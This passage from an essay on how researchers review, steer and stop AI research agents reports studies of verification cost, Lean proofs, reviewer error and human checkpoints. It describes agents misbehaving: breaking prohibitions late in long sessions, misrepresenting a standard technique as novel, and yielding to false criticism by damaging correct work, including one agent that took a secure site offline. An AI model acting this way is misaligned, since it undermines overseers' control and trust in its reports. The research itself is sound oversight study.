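Feng and Liu give no timings, but people who grade difficult AI output report the same problem. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often have to work through a long chain of reasoning in detail themselves before they can spot the errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. These remarks draw on experience rather than measurement, but they make the argument credible for long derivations.

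### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Wei points out that many tasks, by contrast, are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. For other tasks, the work is about equal. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers and includes some data-processing programs, which fits Feng and Liu's view of the script. Still other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

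The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Feng and Liu's reviewer retraces the agent's steps, whereas a person checking a Sudoku can ignore how the solver got there. Review takes little effort when the researcher can test the result itself against a clear condition, and a lot when the main reason to believe the result is how the agent reached it.

The table applies this to research. Some of the examples come from Wei or from Feng and Liu, and the placement of the rest is approximate.

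| Task | How the researcher can check it | Cost compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Find a counterexample to a conjecture | Test whether it meets the stated conditions | Usually far lower |
| Repair code that fails a good test | Run the test | Far lower |
| Find papers on a topic | Look up each paper and read its abstract | Lower, but this won't reveal missing papers |
| Write a script that cleans data | Trace what it does to each kind of record | About the same |
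| Choose a statistical analysis | Work out which analysis suits the data | About the same |
| Summarise ten papers | Read the ten papers | About the same |
| Suggest why variant B beats LoRA | Run experiments that separate the possible causes | Far higher |

Rejecting an output can also take much less work than accepting it. One invented reference is enough reason to reject a literature survey, but before accepting one, the researcher has to check every reference that matters and consider what the agent left out.

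A task's place in the table can change. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and good tests do for code. Before the agent writes the cleaning script, the researcher could prepare 20 awkward records by hand, along with the correct output for each. Checking the script against them then takes a minute, and the researcher can reuse them after every revision. The check doesn't cover kinds of record that the researcher didn't think to include.

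Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because developers can automatically score millions of attempts at a verifiable task. If he is right, agents will improve fastest where review is already easy, and researchers will spend more of their reviewing time on the tasks near the bottom of the table.

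### A simple model of time and errors

To work out how carefully a researcher should review, suppose each cycle takes $i$ hours to instruct and $v$ hours to review. The agent's output is right with probability $s$. The reviewer catches a wrong output with probability $d$ and never rejects a right one. After a rejection, the agent tries again.

A cycle ends in acceptance if the output is right, or if it is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. The probability of acceptance per cycle is therefore

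$$a = s + (1-s)(1-d).$$

On average it takes $1/a$ cycles to get an accepted output, so the expected time $T$ and the share $w$ of accepted work that is wrong are

$$T = \frac{i+v}{a}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-s)(1-d)}{a}.$$

This example uses a task that the researcher could do alone in six hours, with $i = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$. The review times and detection rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

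| Review | Hours per review ($v$) | Errors caught ($d$) | Average cycles | Expected hours | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | 0.25 | 20% | 1.1 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Moderate | 1.25 | 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Close | 3 | 95% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 5% |

Nearly half of the work that passes a skim is wrong, though skimming appears to give an elevenfold gain in speed. Close review takes slightly longer than doing the task alone, which is the situation Feng and Liu describe. It would still be worthwhile if the researcher working alone makes mistakes in clearly more than 5% of such tasks.

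The best level of review depends on how much work an accepted error causes later. If each one eventually adds $L$ hours of repeated experiments and corrections, the expected total time is $T + wL$. With these numbers, moderate review beats skimming once $L$ exceeds 7 hours, and close review beats moderate review once it exceeds 31. Feng and Liu give similar advice without the arithmetic, saying that a researcher can accept a formatting change at a glance but should verify a statistical claim carefully. A formatting mistake takes minutes to fix, but a leak of test data into training, discovered after a month of experiments, adds far more than 31 hours of work.

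If a prepared test let the researcher catch the same 80% of errors in 15 minutes instead of 75, the expected time would drop from 2.5 hours to 0.83. A test that took three hours to prepare would have saved more time than that by the second accepted result.

The model makes several assumptions that real projects break:

- *Every attempt has the same chance of success.* Feedback should make the second attempt better than the first. But if the agent has already failed twice, the task may simply be too hard for it.
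- *Outputs are either right or wrong.* In practice a researcher may keep a mostly sound analysis and repair one line, which is cheaper than another full cycle.
- *Waiting costs nothing.* The hours count only the researcher's time, although a rejected training run might also use up two days of computing.
- *The reviewer stays equally alert.* Detection rates can fall over a long session.
- *The reviewer never rejects correct work.* Evidence from physics, later in this section, shows that this can be badly wrong.

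### What happens to review when output doubles

Software companies have the best records of what people do when agents give them more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review).

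The company reached its target after ten months. Developers active in a given month submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
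|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages make the reviewers look less diligent than they were. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed reading as before and approved the rest without it. Together, the shares and the growth in volume suggest that about nine times as many pull requests per month received no human review.

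The code doesn't appear to have got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught what people missed, so these results don't show that much of the human review was unnecessary. He and colleagues point out that the measures don't capture maintainability and miss many defects, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Research projects usually have even fewer measures of this kind.

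Review seems to have become thinner more because there was more to review than because reviewers were indifferent to AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the others after the target was announced, took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer.

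*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds something similar in public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI authorship had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for AI-written ones was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Much of the gap probably comes from a small number of prolific contributors whose work gets little review. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

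### Attention and trust

Review counts, like the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, don't show how many errors reviewers caught. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands did measure $d$, which was 13.6% overall, below the 20% assumed for skimming, and only about 5% late in a session.

If a researcher's detection rate fell that far with $s = 0.5$, 49% of the accepted work would be wrong, compared with 50% if nobody reviewed it. A command in a permission prompt is very different from a statistical analysis, so the percentages may not carry over. The decline is still a good reason to review the most important output first and to avoid saving a day's results for one long sitting.

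Trust also affects error detection. Feng and Liu cite Lee and See, who argued that people who trust an automated system too much accept its errors uncritically, while those who trust it too little stop using it. They also cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues showing that a person working with an AI system doesn't always do better than either would alone. For the team to do better, the person has to judge accurately when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. Feng and Liu add that when checking takes a lot of effort, so does this judgement. A researcher who lacks the time or resources to check the output has little basis for deciding how far to trust it, and under deadline pressure may approve a report just because it is polished.

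A researcher can better judge how far to trust an agent's work by checking a few outputs thoroughly instead of all of them lightly. If the researcher closely reviews ten analyses chosen at random from 100 and finds five wrong, skimming the other 90 would be reckless. Finding none wrong is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because an agent with a 10% error rate would get all ten right 35% of the time.

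### What a proof checker takes over

The clearest example of machine review is in mathematics, where definitions, statements and proofs can be written in the programming language Lean so precisely that software can check every step. Translating a proof into Lean used to take specialists a long time. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that recent AI lets mathematicians verify their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

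Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). At one manuscript a day, a mathematician would need almost three working years to read them all.

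The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, notes that around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code but that these three did not. A complete formal proof could not have contained the mistake, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the other manuscripts without Lean code, because finding errors depends on how many people have read the manuscripts closely.

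Formal proofs also reduce how much people have to read. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's planar unit distance problem in May 2026, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. Before the October release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented another set of results, each with a Lean certificate. An accompanying file lists the twelve main results and where each appears in the code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

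In the time-and-error model, a checker that runs before the researcher sees anything raises $s$. If it removes 90% of the wrong outputs and the agent retries until one passes, 91% of the outputs that reach the researcher are right, up from 50%. Skimming them takes 0.51 hours and leaves 7% of accepted work wrong, which is faster and more reliable than moderate review without the checker. These figures assume that the researcher catches the remaining errors as easily as before, which may be optimistic because those are the errors the checker can't detect.

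### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what the author intended. The Xena post gives a miniature example, a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The Lean statement is therefore false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

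This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof passes every check. Of the 290 theorems in the October release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

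An expert can often compare the two statements in minutes, but it can take longer when they depend on definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib, the library that human experts have carefully checked. As of November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally verified a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers the working proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This evidence is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

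Somebody also has to run the check, which can take more memory than a personal machine has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the post's author tried to compile it on a personal machine and ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic provided temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Passing Lean's check doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, because Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking. Such a bug is still a far less likely source of error than a tired human reader.

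In other fields too, passing a check doesn't settle what the result means, and the checks are usually weaker. A program can confirm that the agent scored LoRA and variant B on all 1,000 benchmark questions, but the researcher has to decide whether those questions measure what the lab cares about.

### When the reviewer is wrong

An agent's answer can disagree with the researcher's because the researcher made a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each problem has an answer, numerical or otherwise, that a program can compare with the expert's solution, so marking takes moments. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

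Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more answers as wrong. When they rechecked those answers with the experts who contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It audited 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult, expert-written questions. The audit traced 86 rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader, and only eight to the AI model. In a separate set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, it found benchmark errors in 30. Correcting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 61% to 87%.

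Wrongful rejections become a larger share of all rejections as agents improve. If a reviewer rejects right answers with probability $f$, the fraction of rejected answers that are in fact right is

$$\frac{sf}{sf + (1-s)d}.$$

Suppose a reviewer rejects 2% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 2% of the rejected answers will be right, but if it is right 98% of the time, 55% will be. So when a reviewer disagrees with a strong agent about a well-defined calculation, there is reason to check both the agent's work and the reviewer's before asking for a revision.

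Even with weaker agents, false rejections increase both the time needed per accepted result and the share of accepted results that are wrong. With moderate review and $s = 0.5$, a reviewer who rejected 20% of right outputs would need three hours per accepted result instead of 2.5. The wrong share would rise from 17% to 20%, because the reviewer would accept fewer right outputs but the same number of wrong ones.

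The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two of the less accurate systems in TheoPhysEval, solved a problem about four-dimensional spacetime with formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case. An expert would notice that quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems with web access, made subtler mistakes. In one, it found the right background paper but used the paper's starting data instead of the data in the question. The final number would look reasonable to anyone who didn't compare the two. A reviewer's detection rate $d$ can therefore fall as the agent's success rate rises, and a better agent then helps less than it would if $d$ stayed fixed.

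TheoPhysEval also understates how much work review takes in a real project. Marking the answers was quick because experts had already worked out the solutions, the kind of advance work Wei recommends. A physicist with a new problem has no solution to compare against, and usually tests a special case with a known answer, repeats the calculation by a different method, or gives the same problem to a second agent. Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistake from the same papers.

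Even an answer key prepared by experts catches only some errors. Chandra and colleagues rechecked the experts' faulty solutions because Astra's answers disagreed with them. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, the answers would have matched, and nothing in the grading would have prompted a recheck.

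## Redirect: accepting, revising, changing direction or stopping

After reviewing the output, the researcher can accept it, ask for a revision, change direction or stop the work altogether. Feng and Liu don't list stopping as a separate option, but they write that a researcher's most important contribution is often telling the agent what to stop doing.

After reading the invented report on LoRA and variant B, a researcher could accept the work, ask for revisions, change direction or stop. B was 0.4 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.4, and the agent offered to spend six more hours on higher learning rates for LoRA and on B's failed run.

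| Outcome | In the fine-tuning project | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Record that there is no clear difference, and move on | Enough checking to build on the result |
| Revise | Take up the agent's offer | A specific fault and a way to tell when it is fixed |
| Change direction | Ask whether the benchmark can separate the methods at all | An idea of what else would be worth learning |
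| Stop | Keep LoRA and use the computers for another project | A sense of what the answer is worth |

The agent offered a revision, which is natural because its task was to compare the methods. Anyone who revises assumes that the task was right and that something went wrong in carrying it out. The decision to change direction or stop depends on whether the task itself was right, and checking the output more carefully won't resolve that.

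Suppose B really is 0.4 points better. To halve the standard error, so that the difference is twice as large as the error, the agent needs about four times as many runs, or 27 more than the nine it has. But if the lab would replace LoRA only for a gain of two points, the nine runs already make that unlikely, and the researcher can stop. More generally, continuing is worthwhile if

$$pV - C > A,$$

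where $p$ is the chance that more work gives a useful answer, $V$ is the value of that answer, $C$ is the remaining cost, and $A$ is the net value of the best alternative project. Time already spent doesn't appear. An agent can estimate $C$ and perhaps $p$, but $V$ and $A$ depend on the lab's plans, which it usually can't see.

A negative result is especially hard to act on because, as Feng and Liu point out, the method may be flawed, the evaluation may be wrong, or the result may be an interesting finding. A flawed method is a reason to stop, a wrong evaluation is a reason to revise, and an interesting finding is a reason to change direction. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of the field.

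Projects that recorded what the person did provide better evidence about redirection than counts of how often people interrupt Claude Code or intervene in tasks at OpenAI. Those counts don't separate corrections from changes of direction.

### Fifty experiments and five minutes of steering

*When does autoresearch need a human?* is a 2026 case study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. Prolific put Claude Opus 4.7 in Karpathy's AutoResearch loop and had it fine-tune a small language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each pair. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the preferred answer, so the untrained model scores 0.500 by construction.

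The loop was set to run 50 experiments of about ten minutes each, but only 45 ran because of faults in the harness. After each one, Claude kept the change if the score had improved and otherwise undid it. It varied learning rates, optimiser settings and the training objective. One run reached 0.508, but Claude couldn't reproduce it. After eight hours, the recipe it kept scored 0.492, slightly worse than the starting model.

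A researcher then gave the results to the same model in a conversation and asked it to review them and propose something the loop had not explored. Claude suggested using LoRA and training only on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. That recipe scored 0.628. Without further prompting, Claude then doubled LoRA's rank from 32 to 64 and reached 0.648. The researcher had spent about five minutes on the prompt and a brief look at the proposals.

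Prolific retrained the recipes on the full data and asked 305 participants to compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Recipe | Metric | Preferred to the untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
| Best from the loop | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
| Conversation, rank 32 | 0.628 | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
| Conversation, rank 64 | 0.648 | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

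The participants are a useful check on the metric because it relies on preference labels from GPT-4. They clearly favoured both recipes from the conversation over the untrained model. Their overall ranking put the rank-32 version first, while the metric favoured rank 64, but the direct comparison between those two showed no clear preference.

### Did the researcher supply judgement?

The researcher never mentioned LoRA. Claude had listed it after the tenth experiment as something to try, then ran the rest of the loop without trying it. The researcher only decided that 0.492 was not good enough, asked for something different, and looked quickly at the answer. A rule could handle the first two steps, such as "if no recipe reliably beats the untrained model after 20 experiments, take stock and try something new". Prolific describes the prompt as generic and suggests scheduling similar check-ins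 at fixed intervals or when progress stalls.

The case favours that explanation, but the evidence is limited. Prolific ran one loop on one task, and another run might have tried LoRA unprompted. It didn't vary the prompt, so nobody knows which part of it mattered. It also didn't compare the conversation with a fresh loop that had no human prompt. LoRA and the filtered data were introduced together, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. Prolific also sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people are needed, although its suggestion of automatic check-ins runs against that interest.

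Two longer projects suggest that a reminder to change course may not be enough.

### Ten weeks of recorded interventions

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image classifier over about ten weeks. It ran roughly 100 experiments, all of which it chose itself, changing one thing at a time. The research team recorded the changes it made from outside. Some of the triggers in this table are inferred from the agent's behaviour at the time.

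| Intervention | Trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Issued the research brief | Start of the project | The first experiment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, from 69.7% to 91.1% |
| Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | It was checking the queue itself and misjudging when jobs had finished | A script returned control to the agent when a job ended |
| Gave access to the literature, permitted code changes and required a source or an explicit statement that there was none | Only six of 29 experiments had helped, each by a fraction of a point | Experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%; accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6% |
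| Moved to a larger model and harder dataset, with advice to retune | A milestone | Three earlier training choices turned out to be wrong at the new scale |
| Asked for structural changes instead of new settings | A plateau | The effect can't be separated from that of later changes |
| Required a full reading of the log and added a summary document | The log had outgrown what the agent could use | Later proposals were more coherent, in the team's judgement |
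| Required bold ideas and listed five examples | The agent kept making small changes | It tried adaptations of all five |
| Moved to ImageNet, a much larger benchmark | The next stage of the project | Two of 18 experiments helped, for a total gain of 0.26 points |
| Closed the project | Six failures in a row after the last gain | The team prescribed no new direction |

In these interventions, the team changed the rules, the tools or the scale of the problem, and finally stopped. None of them corrected an individual result. The list also understates the human effort, because people spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and unblocking the agent. If every day of the ten weeks had been active, that would total 70 to 140 hours.

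The third intervention has the clearest effect. Code changes jumped partly because the team authorised them at the same time. The share of experiments that helped is more informative, rising from 21% during the plateau to 38% after the change. But the team changed the tools and the instructions together, and no second agent continued without the changes for comparison. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge both problems.

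Towards the end, the agent could describe what was wrong but didn't act on it. It wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on its current design. When a bold idea failed, it made cautious proposals for several rounds, until someone prompted it to try bold ones again.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this caution after failures to the agent itself. They attribute most of its broader preference for small changes to the workflow, especially the rule for keeping changes, which was essentially the same as in Prolific's loop. If a new approach would lose 0.3 points after the first change but gain a full point after the third, the rule would discard it after the first. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving one experiment in every few for an untried mechanism and letting the agent develop several designs in parallel. Both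 proposals are reasonable, but they come from a single project and haven't been tested.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that regular criticism didn't lead agents to rethink their approach. The researchers gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents got dozens of AI reviews of their drafts, and their self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The two papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

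Those reviewers knew that agents had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models now outperform. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex reproduced nearly all the failures, so they weren't specific to one model.

Prolific's prompt may have worked because it changed Claude's task. In the loop, Claude had to improve on the current recipe, whereas in the conversation it had to propose something new and did not have to return to the old recipe if the first attempt scored badly. A scheduled prompt would probably also have to require a new direction for the next few experiments and keep the loop from rejecting them early. With a model this small, comparing such a loop with one that a researcher redirects would take fairly little compute.

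### Fixed results and open directions

Some research aims at a fixed result, such as proving a lemma, reproducing a table or raising a benchmark score. The researcher can test whether the agent has succeeded, and can sometimes measure how close it is. Other research has only a direction, such as investigating why LoRA is so hard to beat. That investigation might produce a theory of training, reveal a flaw in the benchmark or find nothing, and the researcher has no test for when it is finished.

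In open-ended research, the researcher must judge how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Suppose the agent correctly reports that LoRA and variant B change the model in similar ways. Before choosing the next step, the researcher needs to know what else the agent examined, which ideas it dropped and why, and which it never considered. An idea dropped because of one crashed run may be worth retrying, whereas one that failed a fair test probably isn't.

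The number of paths grows quickly with each decision, so three options at each of four decisions give 81 paths. If the agent makes a mistake while developing one of the first three options, it affects all 27 paths that start there, even if every later step is sound. The most promising path may also score lower for a while before it improves, so ranking the paths by their latest scores can be misleading.

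A project can move between the two kinds of research. Once the researcher picks an explanation for LoRA's success and designs a test, the agent has a fixed result to work towards. Prolific's loop moved in the opposite direction, because although its metric was fixed throughout, the decision that helped was about which kinds of recipe to explore. So even when there is a score to raise, a researcher should occasionally ask the agent to list what it has tried, abandoned and left out.

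### Pausing and editing a run

A researcher who spots a problem halfway through a run needs a way to change the work without losing all of it. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) presents an open-source system built for this. One part of the agent writes the plan as an editable to-do list and another carries it out, while a web page displays each action and file change. The researcher can pause the run, edit the plan, code or data, run commands in the same workspace, and let the agent continue. The system keeps earlier versions of files, so the researcher can go back to one or start a separate branch to try an alternative.

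In the fine-tuning project, a researcher who noticed that all the methods shared a single learning rate could pause, change the script and add a separate learning-rate search for each method to the plan. The researcher could keep the papers and working code, but would have to mark the scores already produced at the shared rate as invalid so that the agent didn't copy them into the final table.

ResearStudio scored 70.9% on the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants. Yang and Weng ran the experiments without human intervention, so the score shows that the system could work well alone at the time, but not whether pausing and editing improve the result.

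Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on websites. About 60% of the way through each task, they sent the agent a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never got the message. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about 38% with the message. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message.

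The models are about a year old, and the tasks are much shorter than a research project. The interruptions were also mild, because none of them invalidated the agent's earlier progress. Changing direction in research often does invalidate earlier progress, so these results probably apply more to revisions than to changes of direction.

### Returning to familiar methods

Agents strongly tend to use established techniques, which makes a change of direction hard to sustain. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, the best that agents produced across a set of AI research tasks. In 44% of them, the agent had layered several known techniques on a standard approach. Only three (1.2%) counted as novel after manual review. Agents were asked for better scores, and combining known techniques is often a sensible way to get them, so novel solutions might be more common in more open research.

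The range of ideas can also shrink during a run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes "exploration collapse", in which agents start with varied ideas but, once something works, settle into exhaustive searches over settings and combinations of models. The agents were also poor judges of novelty. Claude Code repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has long been standard, as a creative breakthrough.

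These studies describe what agents do when no researcher tells them to do otherwise. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested correction more directly and found that models failed to fully incorporate outside feedback. It ruled out the model's confidence, the familiarity of the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, and attempts to fix the problem brought only modest improvement. The models it tested are now old, but more recent work shows that some corrections still lose their effect over time.

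Over a long session, agents seem particularly likely to disregard an instruction to stop doing something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a long software-debugging session with three rules about what they must do and five about what they must not. As the session grew longer, the agents kept following the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions. Compressing a session can make this worse. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites evidence that compression drops instructions about how to work, or what to avoid, far more often than descriptions of what to build.

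A researcher who wants to end an unproductive search should say what will replace it. An agent may gradually stop following "stop tuning the learning rate", while "use the next five experiments to test different training data" gives it a specific task that the researcher can check. The researcher should also add the change to the standing instructions. Safdar and Saadeldin found that rewriting their single instruction document kept the agent on task more reliably than changing the model or its sampling settings. *TellOnce* (2026) automates part of this by turning a correction into a lasting rule with conditions and exceptions. Agents with these rules repeated far fewer violations in later tasks, and their task performance was generally comparable.

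### Giving way when the researcher is wrong

An agent can also accept a correction too readily. This matters more as agents improve, because a larger share of the researcher's objections will be wrong, as the physics benchmarks in the previous section illustrate.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gave five Gemini models finished reports and calculations, followed by a simulated user's criticism. When the criticism was wrong, the models damaged correct work in 41 of 75 cases (54.7%). When it was right, they fixed the problem in 24 of 25. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash damaged all 15 of its correct reports, while the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, damaged none. Even Argon gave way in 8.9% of checks in one of the tests on software changes.

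As a remedy, Bui has the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for them and its confidence before it reads the criticism. With a rule for using this record, the five models damaged correct reports in 12.0% of cases and still fixed 23 of the 25 faulty ones. Writing the same record after reading the criticism only reduced the damage rate to 45.3%. Telling the models to be more stubborn also protected correct answers, but made them reject more valid hints.

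In the earlier example, the agent is right 98% of the time, and the reviewer rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. If the agent responds to objections at the average rates in Bui's test, reviewing every output lowers the share that are wrong only from 2% to roughly 1.5%, because the damage to correct work offsets most of the repairs. With the record, the share falls to roughly 0.8%. An agent this accurate would probably give way to objections less often than the average model, so the example exaggerates the damage.

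Mistaken criticism can do more harm when the agent has access to live files and services. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed 14 models for faults in correct work. The models could not access the evidence that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. The stronger models often did so after finding that the available evidence supported their work. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement security certificate but removed the existing one anyway, which took the secure site offline.

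Mao and colleagues tested a rule that requires new, checkable evidence before an agent undoes verified work. The rule cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models they tested it on. All the accusations in the experiment were false, so it can't show how often the rule would block a justified correction.

A researcher's expectations can influence an agent's result even when the researcher hasn't accused it of anything. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents published papers with their data and code. When the prompt nudged the agents to confirm the published result, their overall accuracy held steady or improved. But when data or code was missing and the right answer was to report that no reproduction was possible, the nudge lowered Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

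In the fine-tuning project, telling the agent "B should be winning, so fix the comparison" encourages it to look for a setting in which B wins. It is safer to ask which learning rates it tried for each method and what evidence would show that the comparison was unfair. If the agent then defends its result with a check that the researcher can repeat, the researcher should run the check before insisting on a revision.

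## Where human decisions reduce errors most

Prolific's researcher got a stalled loop moving with five minutes of steering, which suggests that the timing of human decisions can matter more than their number. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a larger test in economics. Their paper, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, reports 280 studies run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out whether a few fixed decision points make the results more reliable.

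Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), divides each study among eight agents. The language model proposes questions, criticises research designs and writes the paper, while fixed R code prepares the data and runs the statistics. The work also has to pass three gates, which are checkpoints that it cannot pass without an explicit human decision:

- the research question, before any results exist
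- the identification strategy, meaning the basis for claiming that one thing causes another, before the final estimates
- publication

The comparison version used the same model and prompts for the reasoning agents that both versions share. It had no gates, and Claude wrote the data and statistics code itself.

The two versions each produced 25 studies on each of four datasets, 200 in total. The other 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately. Three expert reviewers decided by majority vote whether each study was feasible with the data, whether its causal claim was credible, and whether the text matched the results. Zhu and colleagues found a critical failure in 72 of the 100 ungated studies and 16 of the 100 gated ones.

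### Results by dataset and type of failure

Zhu and colleagues expected the largest improvement on data the model knew least about. They used the number of PubMed search results for each dataset as a rough measure of familiarity.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures without gates or fixed code | Failures with both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
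| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Liaoning population registers, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

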